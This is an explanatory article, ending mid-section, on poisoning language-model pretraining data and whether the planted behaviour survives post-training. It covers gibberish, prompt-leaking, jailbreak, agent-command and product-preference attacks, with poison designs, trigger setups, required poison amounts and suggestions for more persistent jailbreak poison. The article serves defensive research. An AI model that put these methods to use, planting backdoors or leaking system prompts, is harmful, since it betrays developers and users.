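# Poisoning language model pretraining data, and what survives post-training

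## What does it mean to poison pretraining data?

Data poisoning is an attack in which someone adds material to a machine learning model's training data, without tampering with the developer's computers or the finished model. Much of the training data for large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, is text from the public web, where anyone can publish and nobody can check everything. Pretraining poisoning is data poisoning through this web text. Since 2024, several research groups have poisoned models they trained themselves to find out how much planted text it takes, and whether the effect outlasts the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant.

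### How developers build an assistant

The first and largest training stage is pretraining. A model that starts with random parameters learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a huge body of text. For a text of tokens x₁, x₂ and so on, training lowers the loss

L = −Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁),

where p is the probability that the model assigns to the token that really comes next. Every document enters this sum in the same way. An encyclopedia article and a forgery each push the parameters towards making their own wording more probable, and nothing in the formula depends on who wrote the text. The product is the base model, which continues text well but does not reliably follow instructions.

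Post-training covers all training after pretraining. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to imitate example answers. Direct preference optimization (DPO) takes pairs of answers to the same prompt and raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the other. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the model produces its own answers and is rewarded for those that pass an automatic check, such as whether a sum is correct or code runs. GRPO, a common algorithm for RLVR, samples a group of answers to one prompt and shifts probability towards those that score above the group's average.

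Olmo 3, a model family from the Allen Institute for AI, gives a good idea of the proportions because its developers publish all of its data. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) gives the sizes below for the 7-billion-parameter model that reasons step by step before it answers.

| Stage | Material | Size | Who supplies it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Web pages, scientific PDFs and other crawled text | Up to 5.9 trillion tokens | Mostly the public; the developer filters and mixes |
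| Mid-training and long-context training | Selected text on maths, code and general knowledge; long documents | 150 billion tokens | The developer selects or generates it |
| SFT | Prompts with worked answers | About 2.27 million examples | Prompts from public collections and the developer; answers mostly from other models |
| DPO | Pairs of a better and a worse answer | 200,000 pairs | A stronger and a weaker model write the answers |
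| RLVR | Prompts with a way to score the answer | About 100,000 prompts | The developer |

Mid-training continues next-token prediction on more carefully chosen text, and Olmo 3's developers count it as part of building the base model. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) reports that all of Olmo 3's post-training used 45 billion tokens, under 1% of the pretraining total, and gives a similar ratio for SmolLM3, another open model (37.5 billion against 8 trillion). Some variants go through more rounds of training than the table shows. For example, the plain chat version of Olmo 3 starts from the reasoning model's SFT checkpoint and then trains on another 2.2 million SFT examples and about 260,000 DPO pairs, according to *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026).

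Newer recipes blur the boundaries between training stages. *K2-Horizon* (K2 Team, 2026) describes a family of open models, with the largest pretrained on 15.1 trillion tokens and four smaller ones on 22 trillion. Roughly 10 trillion tokens of the pretraining text are synthetic, meaning other models wrote or rewrote them. Mid-training uses another 1.9 trillion tokens and already includes records of agents at work, formatted as conversations. For the largest model, reinforcement learning then comes before SFT, which uses 330 billion tokens, about 2% of the pretraining total. Most poisoning experiments use an older, shorter sequence in which SFT directly follows pretraining.

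### The terms

A poison document is a text that an attacker plants in the training data to produce a behaviour they want. An example is an invented dialogue in which a user asks which of two printer brands is more reliable and the assistant names the attacker's favourite. A trigger is text in the input that sets off the behaviour, such as a rare string of characters at the end of a question. If the behaviour appears only when the trigger is present, it is a backdoor. For example, a chatbot might answer normally until the string appears, and then produce random characters. Untriggered poisoning needs no such string, so everyone who asks about the two printer brands gets the skewed answer, though any user who knows the subject may spot it. A backdoor is harder to notice, but it works only when someone or something puts the trigger into the model's input.

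Two measures describe the amount of poison. The poison count N is the number of poison documents, and the poison rate r is their share of all pretraining tokens. With an average of ℓ tokens per poison document and D tokens in the training set, r = Nℓ/D. The same count can therefore give very different rates. In the experiments reported in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), 250 documents of about 1,680 tokens each came to 420,000 tokens. That is 0.0035% of the training data for a model with 600 million parameters and 0.00016% for one with 13 billion, because the larger model trained on far more text. Both training sets were Chinchilla-optimal, meaning they had about 20 tokens per parameter, the compute-efficient ratio that Hoffmann and colleagues found in 2022. The distinction between count and rate matters a great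 deal for large models, and Souly and colleagues argue that the count determines whether an attack works.

A chat template is the set of markers that shows where the user's and assistant's turns begin and end in a model's input. Each developer picks its own, so a behaviour learned in pretraining may have to carry over to a format that appeared nowhere in the poison. Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* by writing their poison documents as chats in the templates of five published models, none of which matched the template of the model under attack.

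Small chatbots give some garbled or unsafe answers even without poisoning, so experimenters compare the poisoned model with a clean baseline, a model trained in the same way but without the poison. If the poisoned model answers 12 of 100 harmful requests and the baseline answers 10, the poison accounts for at most two of the 12. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of test inputs on which the poisoned behaviour appears, 12% in this example.

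Persistence means that a measurable difference from the clean baseline remains after post-training. This definition follows Zhang and colleagues, who tested for persistence after SFT and DPO. The requirement is weak, since a behaviour that survives in one answer out of twenty would meet it if the clean model never shows that behaviour. Retention is the effect after post-training divided by the effect in the base model, so a fall from 80% to 20% is a retention of one quarter. This ratio often can't be calculated, because many of the behaviours occur in conversation and a base model that hasn't yet learned to converse may be unable to show them. For this reason, Zhang and colleagues give only qualitative examples for their base models.

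### What the attacker can do

The pretraining experiments mostly share a threat model, which is a set of assumptions about what an attacker can and cannot do. The attacker can add documents with any content, up to a fixed limit. In most of the runs by Zhang and colleagues, that limit was 0.1% of the training tokens, or 1 billion per trillion. The documents appear at random positions in the training data, so the attacker cannot save them for the end of pretraining, when little clean text remains. The attacker does not know the model's architecture or its tokenizer (which splits text into tokens), and cannot influence post-training.

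*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) studies agents, which are models whose outputs run as commands on a computer. Its attacker is more limited still, and also knows nothing about the clean data mixture, the optimization settings, or the system prompt and tools that the finished agent will use. Souly and colleagues also require the model to behave normally whenever the trigger is absent, because otherwise someone would notice.

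This threat model assumes that the poison documents get into the training set. Hu and colleagues name this as their only assumption, but real web text passes through deduplication and quality filters before training. Zhang and colleagues argue that poison written in ordinary English would get past most such filters, and concede that a filter for improbable text might catch documents full of gibberish. They did not test either claim. The experiments therefore measure the effect of a given amount of poison in the data, but not how hard it is to get that amount in.

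### Why pretraining data are easier to reach

Pretraining sets are too large for anyone to read. Reading 300 tokens a minute without sleep, one person would need about 37,000 years to get through Olmo 3's 5.9 trillion tokens. The data also comes from sources that outsiders can write to. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) estimated that, without other defences, an attacker could edit 6.5% of English Wikipedia's documents in time for a data dump, though they expected rate limits and IP bans to keep a real attacker below that. Wikipedia made up 4.3% of the pretraining data for OLMo, the predecessor of Olmo 3, and Zhang and colleagues conclude that Wikipedia alone could carry poison up to 0.27% of that dataset. This is weak evidence that a rate of 0.1% is practical, because an attacker would still have to replace more than 2% of the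 encyclopedia's text at once. Poisoning a few hundred documents would be a much smaller task.

Carlini and colleagues also looked for signs that someone had already tampered with web-scale data. They checked two image collections whose publishers distribute web addresses rather than the images, so the content at an address can change after publication. They found no evidence of an attack.

Post-training datasets are smaller, and developers usually choose or commission them privately, often with manual checks. This makes them harder for outsiders to poison, though not impossible. Souly and colleagues point out that outside contractors write some fine-tuning data and that an attacker could infiltrate those contractors. Some developers also train on what users submit. The Olmo 3 recipe includes about 83,000 SFT prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations between the public and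 a chatbot. The developers had another model write new answers to these prompts, so an outsider who got a prompt into WildChat would not have controlled the answer that Olmo 3 learned to imitate.

### From small classifiers to full pretraining runs

Data poisoning is older than today's language models. Biggio and colleagues published poisoning attacks on support vector machines, an earlier kind of classifier, in 2012, and by 2017 Chen and colleagues had described backdoors that a trigger activates. Around 2020 several groups planted hidden behaviours in language models that were small by current standards. Researchers then turned to instruction tuning, a form of SFT on many tasks phrased as instructions. In *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning*, Wan, Wallace and colleagues (2023) showed that as few as 100 poison examples could make models of 770 million to 11 billion parameters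 misjudge texts containing a chosen phrase, even on tasks with no poisoned examples. They were considering attackers who add poison through user-submitted training data. Their fine-tuning sets had only about 500 examples for each of ten tasks, so 100 poison examples made up around 2% of the data, a share no attacker could expect to reach on the open web. In the same year Rando and Tramèr attacked the human preference data that developers use in reinforcement learning.

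Pretraining itself remained untested mainly because each experiment requires training a large model from scratch, which is expensive. Early in 2024 Hubinger and colleagues showed that backdoors in their "sleeper agents" survived safety training, but they had inserted the backdoors by fine-tuning already pretrained models. Later that year Zhang and colleagues ran what they describe as the first test of poisoning from pretraining through post-training. They pretrained models of 600 million to 7 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens with poison mixed in, then trained each one with SFT and DPO for helpfulness and safety. They planted four behaviours, each in its own set of models, and reported that three persisted. In 2025 Souly and colleagues used larger pretraining runs but no realistic post-training, and in 2026 Hu and colleagues tested agents with a pipeline that continues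 to RLVR.

### The behaviours and how researchers measure them

The percentages in these studies are not directly comparable, because each behaviour has its own measure. For gibberish, the usual measure is perplexity, the exponential of the average negative log-probability that a second model assigns to each token. A perplexity above 100 means that the typical token had a probability of less than 1%. For product preferences, Zhang and colleagues compare the probabilities of two prepared answers instead of counting written recommendations. The attack succeeds if the answer favouring the attacker's choice is even slightly more probable.

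Counting repeated attempts changes the figures most. Hu and colleagues report Pass@32, the share of prompts on which at least one of 32 attempts produces the attacker's command. They argue that a deployed agent encounters the trigger many times and the attacker needs only one success. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, Pass@32 equals 1 − (1 − p)³², so a 2% chance per attempt gives a Pass@32 of 48%. Their appendix also reports the success rate for a single attempt.

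| Behaviour | What the attacker wants | Trigger | Measure of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gibberish ("denial of service") | Useless output whenever a certain text is in the input | Yes | Zhang and colleagues: share of answers with perplexity above 100. Souly and colleagues: rise in perplexity after the trigger, where more than 50 counts as success |
| Prompt leakage | Private instructions or data from the model's input | Yes | Zhang and colleagues: longest word sequence shared by prompt and answer, gaps allowed, divided by prompt length; also the best of 10 attempts |
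| Bypassed refusals | Answers to harmful requests | Yes | Zhang and colleagues: share of answers that a safety classifier labels unsafe |
| Language switch | A change from English to German, as a test case for targeted changes | Yes | Souly and colleagues: ASR, plus the share of answers that stay in English with no trigger or with a near-miss |
| Shifted preferences and false comparisons | Favour for one product, or belief in a wrong fact | None | Zhang and colleagues: share of pairs in which the attacker's answer is the more probable, minus the clean baseline's share |
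| False medical statements | Medical misinformation for anyone who asks | None | Share of answers that reviewers judge harmful |
| Harmful agent actions | The attacker's command runs on the user's machine | Yes | Hu and colleagues: Pass@32, and the rate per single attempt |

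## Can a hidden trigger make an aligned chatbot produce gibberish?

A hidden trigger can do this in small models. Zhang and colleagues planted a gibberish backdoor in the pretraining data of five models, then used SFT and DPO to train each one to be a helpful and safe chatbot. The chatbots still answered with gibberish for up to 100% of prompts containing the trigger. This was the most potent of the study's four attacks, so the researchers used it to test how little poisoned data the attack needs.

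### The experimental design

All four attacks use the same training pipeline. Zhang and colleagues used OLMo's standard architectures with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters, and made three more, with 604 million, 2 billion and 4 billion, by changing the number and width of the layers. They trained each model from scratch on 100 billion tokens from Dolma, the public dataset behind OLMo, which is about 5% of a full OLMo run. They also compressed the learning-rate schedule, which shrinks the parameter updates as training goes on, so each model completed the full schedule in this shorter run.

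Poison made up 0.1% of the tokens, or about 100 million out of 100 billion. The poison chats use the templates of GPT-3.5-Turbo, Llama 2, Llama 3, Gemma and Falcon. OLMo's own template has different wording, and its markers are special tokens reserved for the developer, while the poison spells out its markers in ordinary characters. The 7-billion-parameter base models learned to reproduce the borrowed formats perfectly, and a backdoor could easily have worked only in those formats.

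Zhang and colleagues post-trained the models with SFT and then DPO, broadly following the Llama 3 recipe. In SFT, the models learned helpfulness from OpenAssistant, a public collection of conversations written by volunteers, and safety from HH-RLHF, a dataset in which people marked the better of two answers. Some of the preferred answers in HH-RLHF are unsafe, so the researchers used a safety classifier to remove them. DPO used the same two datasets.

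### What the poison teaches

In the gibberish attack, each poison document is a short conversation in which the user's message contains the trigger and the assistant replies with random characters. The reply is different in every document, so the model can't lower its loss by memorising one string. If each character is chosen at random from K equally likely options, the best possible prediction gives each option a probability of 1/K. The model can only learn to drop its usual predictions after the trigger and spread its probability over many characters. Souly and colleagues, who later reproduced the attack, describe the effect as a collapse of the model's output distribution.

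Zhang and colleagues call this a denial-of-service attack, a computer security term for an attack that makes a service unusable. They suggest that copyright holders might want to use it. Many chatbots use retrieval-augmented generation, in which software fetches documents and adds them to the model's input before the model answers. A publisher who objects to this could put the trigger on its own web pages. A user who asked for a summary of one of its articles would then get gibberish, even without typing anything unusual. A saboteur could use the same method against a company whose chatbot reads outside documents.

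A weakness of both uses is that everyone can see the damage. A company that traced the gibberish to the trigger could delete that text from whatever its chatbot reads. The publisher's protection would also fail against any model that had not trained on the poisoned data.

### Measuring gibberish with perplexity

To count gibberish automatically, Zhang and colleagues had Llama-3-8B-Instruct judge the perplexity of each answer. If q is the probability that the judge assigns to a token, an answer of n tokens, y₁ to yₙ, has the perplexity

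PPL = exp(−(1/n) Σ log q(yₜ | y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)).

Perplexity is one divided by the geometric mean of the token probabilities. At the threshold of 100, the judge gives the tokens a geometric mean probability of 1/100, the same as if each were drawn from 100 equally likely tokens.

Suppose the judge gives the four tokens of a normal answer probabilities of 0.5, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.4. Their product is 0.004. One divided by 0.004 is 250, and the fourth root of 250 is about 4, so the answer has a perplexity of about 4. Four random tokens might get 0.01, 0.001, 0.005 and 0.02. Their product is one in a billion, which gives a perplexity of about 178, well over the threshold. A single odd token is not enough to cross the threshold, because probabilities of 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.0001 give a perplexity of only about 17.

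Perplexity can miss useless text and can also flag correct answers as gibberish. If a model repeats one phrase forever, the judge can soon predict the text, so perplexity stays low. A correct one-word answer may be hard for the judge to predict and so count as gibberish. The clean baseline model also gives one-word answers, so its score gives an idea of how often this second error happens.

### The effect after SFT and DPO

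The test prompts were tasks from Unnatural Instructions, a dataset written largely by a language model, with the trigger added after each task. One task describes a situation and asks whether the person in it is happy, sad or confused. The poisoned 7-billion-parameter chatbot answered with a long run of symbols and stray letters. Clean models also received prompts with the trigger, which rules out the possibility that an unfamiliar string alone would confuse any small model.

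The backdoor persisted after SFT alone and after SFT followed by DPO. Zhang and colleagues plot the share of gibberish for each model size, but the only figure they state is the maximum, 100%. They see no clear relation between model size and vulnerability to this attack. Without the trigger, the poisoned chatbots produced no more gibberish than the clean ones.

The study gives no exact figure for retention, but it must be close to 1 or higher in any chatbot that produces gibberish on nearly every triggered prompt, because the effect in the base model cannot exceed 100%. SFT and DPO therefore removed almost none of the effect in those chatbots.

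### How little poison is enough

Zhang and colleagues then repeated the pretraining and post-training for all five model sizes at three lower poison rates, each a tenth of the one before.

| Poison rate | Poison tokens in 100 billion | Result after post-training |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 100 million | Gibberish on up to 100% of triggered prompts |
| 0.01% | 10 million | Similar to 0.1% at every model size |
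| 0.001% | 1 million | Lowest rate with a clear, persistent effect |
| 0.0001% | 100,000 | Below the rate at which the effect becomes clear |

Cutting the poison to a tenth therefore made little difference, and the backdoor persisted even at a hundredth. The minimum lies between the last two rows, which differ by a factor of ten. Souly and colleagues reproduced the attack with 420,000 poison tokens, which is within this range, although their models had no post-training.

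A poisoning rate of 0.001% makes the attack much more practical than a rate of 0.1%. An attacker using only Wikipedia would have to replace about 0.02% of its text to reach the lower rate, compared with more than 2% for the higher one. The random characters would still have to get past Wikipedia's editors and the developer's filters.

The sweep doesn't show whether the rate or the absolute amount of poison matters, because every model trained on 100 billion tokens and the two always changed together. For Olmo 3's 5.9 trillion tokens, a rate of 0.001% would be 59 million tokens of poison. But if the absolute amount matters, the one million tokens that made up 0.001% in the sweep might be enough.

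### How far the result carries

The models are weak compared with fully trained ones. Zhang and colleagues compared their clean base models with the original OLMo models on eight standard benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice questions about science and common sense. The tokens per parameter below are calculated from the 100 billion training tokens.

| Model size | Tokens per parameter | Average score | Original OLMo |
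|---|---|---|---|
| 604 million | 166 | 47% | – |
| 1 billion | 100 | 49% | 56% |
| 2 billion | 50 | 50% | – |
| 4 billion | 25 | 50% | – |
| 7 billion | 14 | 51% | 63% |

Zhang and colleagues consider the gap small enough that their models reasonably approximate fully trained ones. This is plausible for gibberish, because producing it takes so little skill. But the table weakens any conclusion about model size. The largest model has more than ten times as many parameters as the smallest but scores only four points higher, and it is the only one trained on fewer than the Chinchilla-optimal 20 tokens per parameter. These five models would therefore hardly show whether more capable models are more or less vulnerable. Zhang and colleagues themselves suggest incomplete training as a possible reason they found no pattern.

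It's also unclear how a longer training run would affect the backdoor. At a fixed poison rate, a full OLMo run would contain 20 times as much poison, and Zhang and colleagues expect more training to make poisoning more salient. But if an attacker had a fixed number of documents, the extra training would add only clean text.

Post-training was light by the standards of 2026. The models went through SFT and DPO on two public datasets, with no mid-training beforehand and no reinforcement learning afterwards. Souly and colleagues call the earlier evidence on persistence inconclusive, partly because Zhang and colleagues trained their large models on too few tokens. Hu and colleagues did use RLVR, but they tested a backdoor that runs commands. None of the three studies shows how RLVR affects a gibberish backdoor.

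Each combination of poison and model size also seems to have had only one training run. Zhang and colleagues planned to release 105 model checkpoints, covering seven poisoning settings, five sizes and three training stages, which leaves no room for repeats with different random seeds. A chance difference between runs could hardly explain a jump to nearly 100% gibberish, but it could matter near the minimum poison rate, where one run might produce a working backdoor and another might not. Each attack also had its own models. This keeps the comparison with the clean baseline simple, but the experiment cannot show whether several backdoors in the same web data would interfere with each other.

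Zhang and colleagues also did not test the trigger as it might appear in the copyright scenario. They put it at the end of an instruction, whereas on a publisher's page it might be in the middle of a long article, surrounded by other retrieved text.

Gibberish is an easy behaviour to learn. Any sufficiently random string counts as a success, so the model doesn't need to know the subject or write a grammatical sentence. Anthropic, which took part in the 250-document study, describes that study's backdoors as simple and their behaviours as low-stakes. Harder behaviours can require more than the same method. When Hu and colleagues used chat-style poison at the same 0.1% rate to make an agent run one particular command, the backdoor was much weaker than one planted through ordinary prose.

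## Can the poison leak prompts or bypass safety training?

Poisoned pretraining data can make a chatbot repeat its prompt when it sees a trigger, but nobody has shown that it can make a chatbot ignore its safety training. Zhang and colleagues tested both attacks with the same five model sizes and post-training as for the gibberish backdoor, and again poisoned 0.1% of the training tokens. The backdoor for leaking prompts persisted through post-training. The one for answering harmful requests did not consistently increase unsafe answers, and the researchers gave opposite explanations for this in two versions of their paper.

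### Why a prompt may be private

A company that builds a product on a language model usually writes a system prompt, a set of instructions that the software puts before the user's first message. It might tell the model to act as a shop's assistant, explain the refund policy and forbid comments about competitors. Users don't normally see this text, and some companies want to keep it secret because a competitor could use it to copy the product. The software can also add private data to the input, such as a customer's past orders or an internal document.

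People already get ordinary chatbots to reveal their system prompts by asking in carefully worded ways, but finding a wording that works can take many attempts. Zhang and colleagues point out that with a backdoor, an attacker would only need to type the trigger into the chat. They call this attack context extraction, because a model's context is all the text in its input.

### Learning to repeat

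Each poison document is a chat in which the user makes an ordinary request followed by the trigger, and the assistant repeats the request word for word. For example, a user who asks for a list of European countries in alphabetical order gets that request back. The requests come from OpenAssistant, which the researchers also used in post-training.

As in the gibberish attack, the correct answer differs in every document. But here each token of the answer is already in the input, so a model can predict the answer almost perfectly by copying the request. Souly and colleagues nevertheless count both attacks as simple collapses of the model's output.

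The 7-billion-parameter model could already repeat prompts before post-training. Zhang and colleagues write that it reproduced a 50-token prompt exactly, but the answer they print omits 15 words from the middle of the 39-word prompt.

### The leakage score

To measure partial leaks like this one, Zhang and colleagues use the longest common subsequence of the prompt and the answer. This is the longest series of words that appears in both texts in the same order, even if other words come in between. For a prompt p and an answer g,

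leakage = LCS(p, g) / |p|,

where LCS(p, g) is the number of words in that series and |p| is the number of words in the prompt. The researchers count tokens, but words are easier to follow.

Suppose a shop's system prompt is "Never reveal the discount code BLUE42 to customers", which has eight words.

| Answer | Longest common subsequence | Leakage |
|---|---|---|
| "I can help with orders and returns" | None | 0% |
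| "The discount code for customers is BLUE42" | "the discount code BLUE42" | 4/8 = 50% |
| "Never reveal the discount code to customers" | The whole answer | 7/8 = 88% |
| "Never reveal the discount code BLUE42 to customers" | The whole answer | 8/8 = 100% |

The second answer reveals the secret code but scores lower than the third, which doesn't contain it. The score is therefore a good measure of how much wording leaks, but not of how much harm the leak does. Extra text doesn't lower the score, because the formula divides by the length of the prompt, not the answer. After post-training, the 7-billion-parameter chatbot repeated one test prompt in full and then added a stray remark about the purpose of the question, an answer that would still score 100%.

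By the same measure, the sample from the base model scores 24/39, or about 62%.

An attacker can ask more than once, so Zhang and colleagues drew 10 answers to each test prompt and kept the highest score. They sampled at a temperature of 1, which picks each token with the probability the model gives it, so the answers vary. For example, if a model repeats the full prompt in 20% of its answers and leaks 10% of it in the rest, a single answer leaks 28% on average. The chance of at least one full copy in 10 answers would be 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%, and the average best score would be about 90%.

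This rule slightly favours the attacker, because the researchers know the prompt and can pick the closest of the 10 answers, while a real attacker would have to guess. But wording repeated in several answers would be a strong clue.

### Which models leaked more

Zhang and colleagues compared giving poisoned models the trigger with giving clean models a hand-written request for the prompt, taken from earlier work by three of the same researchers. At 604 million parameters, the trigger leaked slightly less than the request. In larger models it leaked more, and the gap grew as the attacker took more samples. It is unclear whether this advantage holds for the 1-billion-parameter model, because the paper reports it only for models above that size in one sentence and for every size above 604 million in another.

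This comparison is stricter than the usual one, in which a clean model sees the same trigger and is unlikely to repeat its prompt. The backdoor may therefore have persisted in the smallest model too, even though a well-worded request worked better at that size.

It's unclear why the larger models leaked more. In the first version of the paper, Zhang and colleagues suggested that larger models may learn malicious patterns more easily during pretraining. In the final version, they suggest that larger models may be more vulnerable because they follow instructions better. If larger models learn all malicious patterns more easily, every backdoor should become more dangerous with size, but if the cause is instruction-following, this may be true only of behaviours that need some skill. However, the hand-written request also needs a model that follows instructions, so it should work better on larger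 models too. The experiment used five weak models that differ little in ability, so it can't distinguish between the two explanations.

### From test prompts to real secrets

The test was easier than stealing a real system prompt. In both the poison documents and the test, the text to repeat was in the same message as the trigger. A real system prompt comes before the user's message, in a separate part of the chat template, and can be thousands of words long. The model would have to apply behavior learned on short requests to a long text elsewhere in its input. The test also didn't include an instruction to keep the text secret, which many real system prompts contain.

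A company could defend itself by checking each answer for long passages from its system prompt. This should work well against a backdoor that copies text word for word.

The poison may also fail to reach the model intact. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) studied the effect of having another model rewrite web text before training. Rewriting removed the signal from poison that teaches a model to repeat instructions and from gibberish poison, but about two-thirds of the false or biased claims in their other poison survived. This is probably because rewriting is meant to preserve a text's meaning, and a reply that only repeats the question has little meaning to preserve. Developers who also train on the original web text would not get the full benefit.

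*Train Once, Answer All* (2025) included the prompt-leaking backdoor in a pretraining run but tested the model without any safety tuning, so it adds no evidence on whether the backdoor survives such tuning.

### The jailbreak backdoor

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to answer a request that its safety training taught it to refuse. Many jailbreaks have to be searched for, often with an automatic method that tries many variations. Zhang and colleagues wanted a universal jailbreak backdoor, a single trigger that would work with any harmful request and need no search. Rando and Tramèr had already created one by poisoning the human preference data used in post-training.

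In each poison document, the user makes a harmful request followed by the trigger, and the assistant gives an unsafe answer. The requests come from HH-RLHF, the dataset that later supplied the safe answers for SFT and DPO, so post-training covered the same kinds of request as the poison, but never with the trigger.

Zhang and colleagues added the trigger to harmful requests from JailbreakBench, a public jailbreak benchmark, and gave these requests to both the poisoned and the clean finished chatbots. A safety classifier, Llama-Guard-2, then labelled each answer as safe or unsafe. The poisoned models showed no consistent sign of being less safe than the clean ones after either SFT or DPO.

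The test could have missed a small effect. JailbreakBench contains 100 harmful requests. If each model answers each request once and 30% of the answers are unsafe, the standard error is about 4.6 percentage points for that rate and about 6.5 for the difference between two such rates. A real increase of five points could easily go undetected, though an effect as strong as that of the gibberish backdoor could not.

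The classifier also can't show whether the model refused. A chatbot that starts to comply and then produces nonsense may get the same "safe" label as one that declines, and the poisoned models often produced nonsense when given the trigger. In one printed example, a clean and a poisoned model both get a request for help obtaining prescription drugs illegally. The clean model replies that it is no expert and refers the user to a professional, then adds confused remarks. The poisoned model writes broken sentences that mention fake doctors' orders but contain no usable advice.

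So the trigger had an effect that outlasted post-training, but not the one the attacker wanted. Zhang and colleagues count only the intended behaviours when they write that three of their four attacks persisted.

### Did safety training remove the backdoor?

In the first version of the paper, from October 2024, Zhang and colleagues concluded that ordinary safety training had overwritten the backdoor. They contrasted this with Hubinger and colleagues' "sleeper agents", whose backdoors had mostly survived such training. If Zhang and colleagues were right, a developer could rely on SFT and DPO to remove at least this kind of poison.

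Zhang and colleagues reject that conclusion in the final version, published at the ICLR conference in 2025. They write that the models could not reliably give coherent answers to unsafe requests even before safety training. They suggest that jailbreaking may need more poison than the other attacks, because the model has to learn to hold a conversation from the poison documents alone. If they are right, SFT and DPO had no working backdoor to remove, so the result is not evidence that they would remove one from a better model.

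The printed output from the 7-billion-parameter base model supports the later explanation. When a prompt containing the trigger asks for a way to smuggle drugs through airport security, the model replies that it doesn't know a great way and then produces nonsense. With the same amount of poison, the base models with the other backdoors did much better, repeating most of a prompt or convincingly recommending the attacker's product. But the smuggling answer is a single example, and the researchers give no success rate for the base models.

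Such a rate would also be hard to interpret. Souly and colleagues point out that a base model normally continues harmful text with more harmful text, because it has not yet learned to refuse. If a clean base model also complies, then compliance after the trigger is not evidence of a backdoor. A test on the base model can show whether it can write a coherent harmful answer, but the trigger's effect can be measured only after safety training has made refusal the normal response.

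Weakness can't be the whole explanation either. After post-training, the clean models could answer the same requests in mostly understandable sentences, and the poisoned models had the same size and training. If the poisoned models had only failed to learn the backdoor, they should have answered like the clean ones. Instead, the trigger made their answers worse. They may have linked the trigger to the poison conversations, which they had learned to imitate badly, and post-training did not fully break that link. This is a guess, but it fits the examples better than the claim that safety training overwrote the backdoor.

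Souly and colleagues still cite the experiment as evidence that jailbreak backdoors mostly do not persist. In an appendix, they add that their own pretraining attacks did not survive post-training. Those attacks made models produce gibberish or German, so we can't infer from them what happened to the jailbreak backdoor.

### Did the poison teach the trigger at all?

The design of the poison suggests another possible reason for the failure. During pretraining, a trigger is useful to the model only if it makes the following text easier to predict. For a behaviour b, the reduction in loss is

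gain = log p(b | request, trigger) − log p(b | request).

Suppose a base model switches to random characters once in a million replies without a trigger and almost always with one. The trigger's gain in log probability is about 14 (natural log). If the same model complies with a harmful request 90% of the time without a trigger, a perfect trigger raises this to 100%, a gain of about 0.1. These numbers are invented, but they show how weakly training pushes the model to learn that the trigger matters for compliance. The model could fit the poison documents almost as well by learning that assistants answer every request.

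Safety training would then teach the model to refuse harmful requests, and nothing in the earlier data would mark the trigger as an exception. The exception would be much clearer if the poison also included examples of refusing harmful requests when the trigger is absent. Souly and colleagues used this kind of contrast when they added a jailbreak backdoor to an 8-billion-parameter chatbot through fine-tuning. That model was already capable and the poison came at the end of its training, so this result doesn't show that the contrast would be enough in pretraining.

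### No test in a more capable model

No published study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have tested a jailbreak backdoor planted during the pretraining of a more capable model. The main obstacle is the amount of training required. Souly and colleagues write that a jailbreak would have been the ideal second behaviour for their pretraining experiments, but measuring it would have required finishing pretraining and then doing instruction and safety training for every run. They chose a switch from English to German because they could measure it at any point during pretraining.

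Other recent work leaves the same gap. *Train Once, Answer All* covers gibberish and prompt leakage but not jailbreaks. Graf and colleagues list jailbreaking among an attacker's possible goals but test only shifted preferences. Hu and colleagues put poisoned models through SFT, DPO and RLVR, including training on safe answers from HH-RLHF, but their backdoor always produces the same command. A jailbroken model has to write a different answer to each request, and Hu and colleagues leave open whether behaviours that a model can't reduce to a memorised string would last as well.

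Their success with ordinary prose is a reason to retry the jailbreak with different poison, since Zhang and colleagues used only sample chats. The poison could instead be prose describing how an assistant behaves when it sees the trigger. The model would not have to learn to converse from that prose, and SFT could teach it that later.

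## Can it steer opinions and product preferences without a trigger?

Zhang and colleagues planted one behaviour that needs no trigger, which they call belief manipulation. The poisoned model favours one product over a rival, or gets a factual comparison wrong, no matter who asks. They found a consistent bias after SFT and DPO. In 2026, Graf and colleagues tested mostly smaller models and found that SFT alone removed most of the effect, and almost all of it in their two largest models. Neither group counted how often a chatbot's written answers recommend the attacker's product.

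### Competing with clean text

Almost no clean documents contain a backdoor's trigger, so the model learns everything about the trigger from the attacker. Without a trigger, an attacker who wants the model to prefer one printer brand over another must compete with the reviews, forum posts and advertisements about both brands that are already in the training data.

A simple calculation shows why this could matter. Suppose that N poison documents all favour brand A, and that C clean documents compare the same two brands, with a share s of them favouring A. A model that reproduced these proportions exactly would favour A with probability

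p(A) = (N + sC) / (N + C).

With 250 poison documents and 750 evenly split clean ones, p(A) is 62.5%. If the developer trains on ten times as much web text and the number of clean documents grows to 7,500, p(A) falls to 51.6%. For a backdoor, almost no clean documents contain the trigger, so p(A) stays near 100% however large the training set is. Souly and colleagues concluded that a nearly constant number of poison documents is enough, but they tested only backdoors, so their conclusion may not hold for poisoning without a trigger.

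In a real model, text about one question can affect answers to others. Poison about a printer's reliability may also change answers about ink costs, and clean text about the brand's other products may counteract the poison. Still, poisoning should work best on subjects with little other text, such as a new product. Graf and colleagues make a similar point about languages with little text on the web, where the same amount of poison would make up a larger share of the text.

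A company also can't block this attack by deleting a trigger string from its chatbot's input, as it could with the gibberish backdoor. Zhang and colleagues point out that companies would profit if chatbots recommended their products, and that others may want to shift public opinion. Their experiment covers products and checkable facts, but not political opinions.

### A hundred comparisons at once

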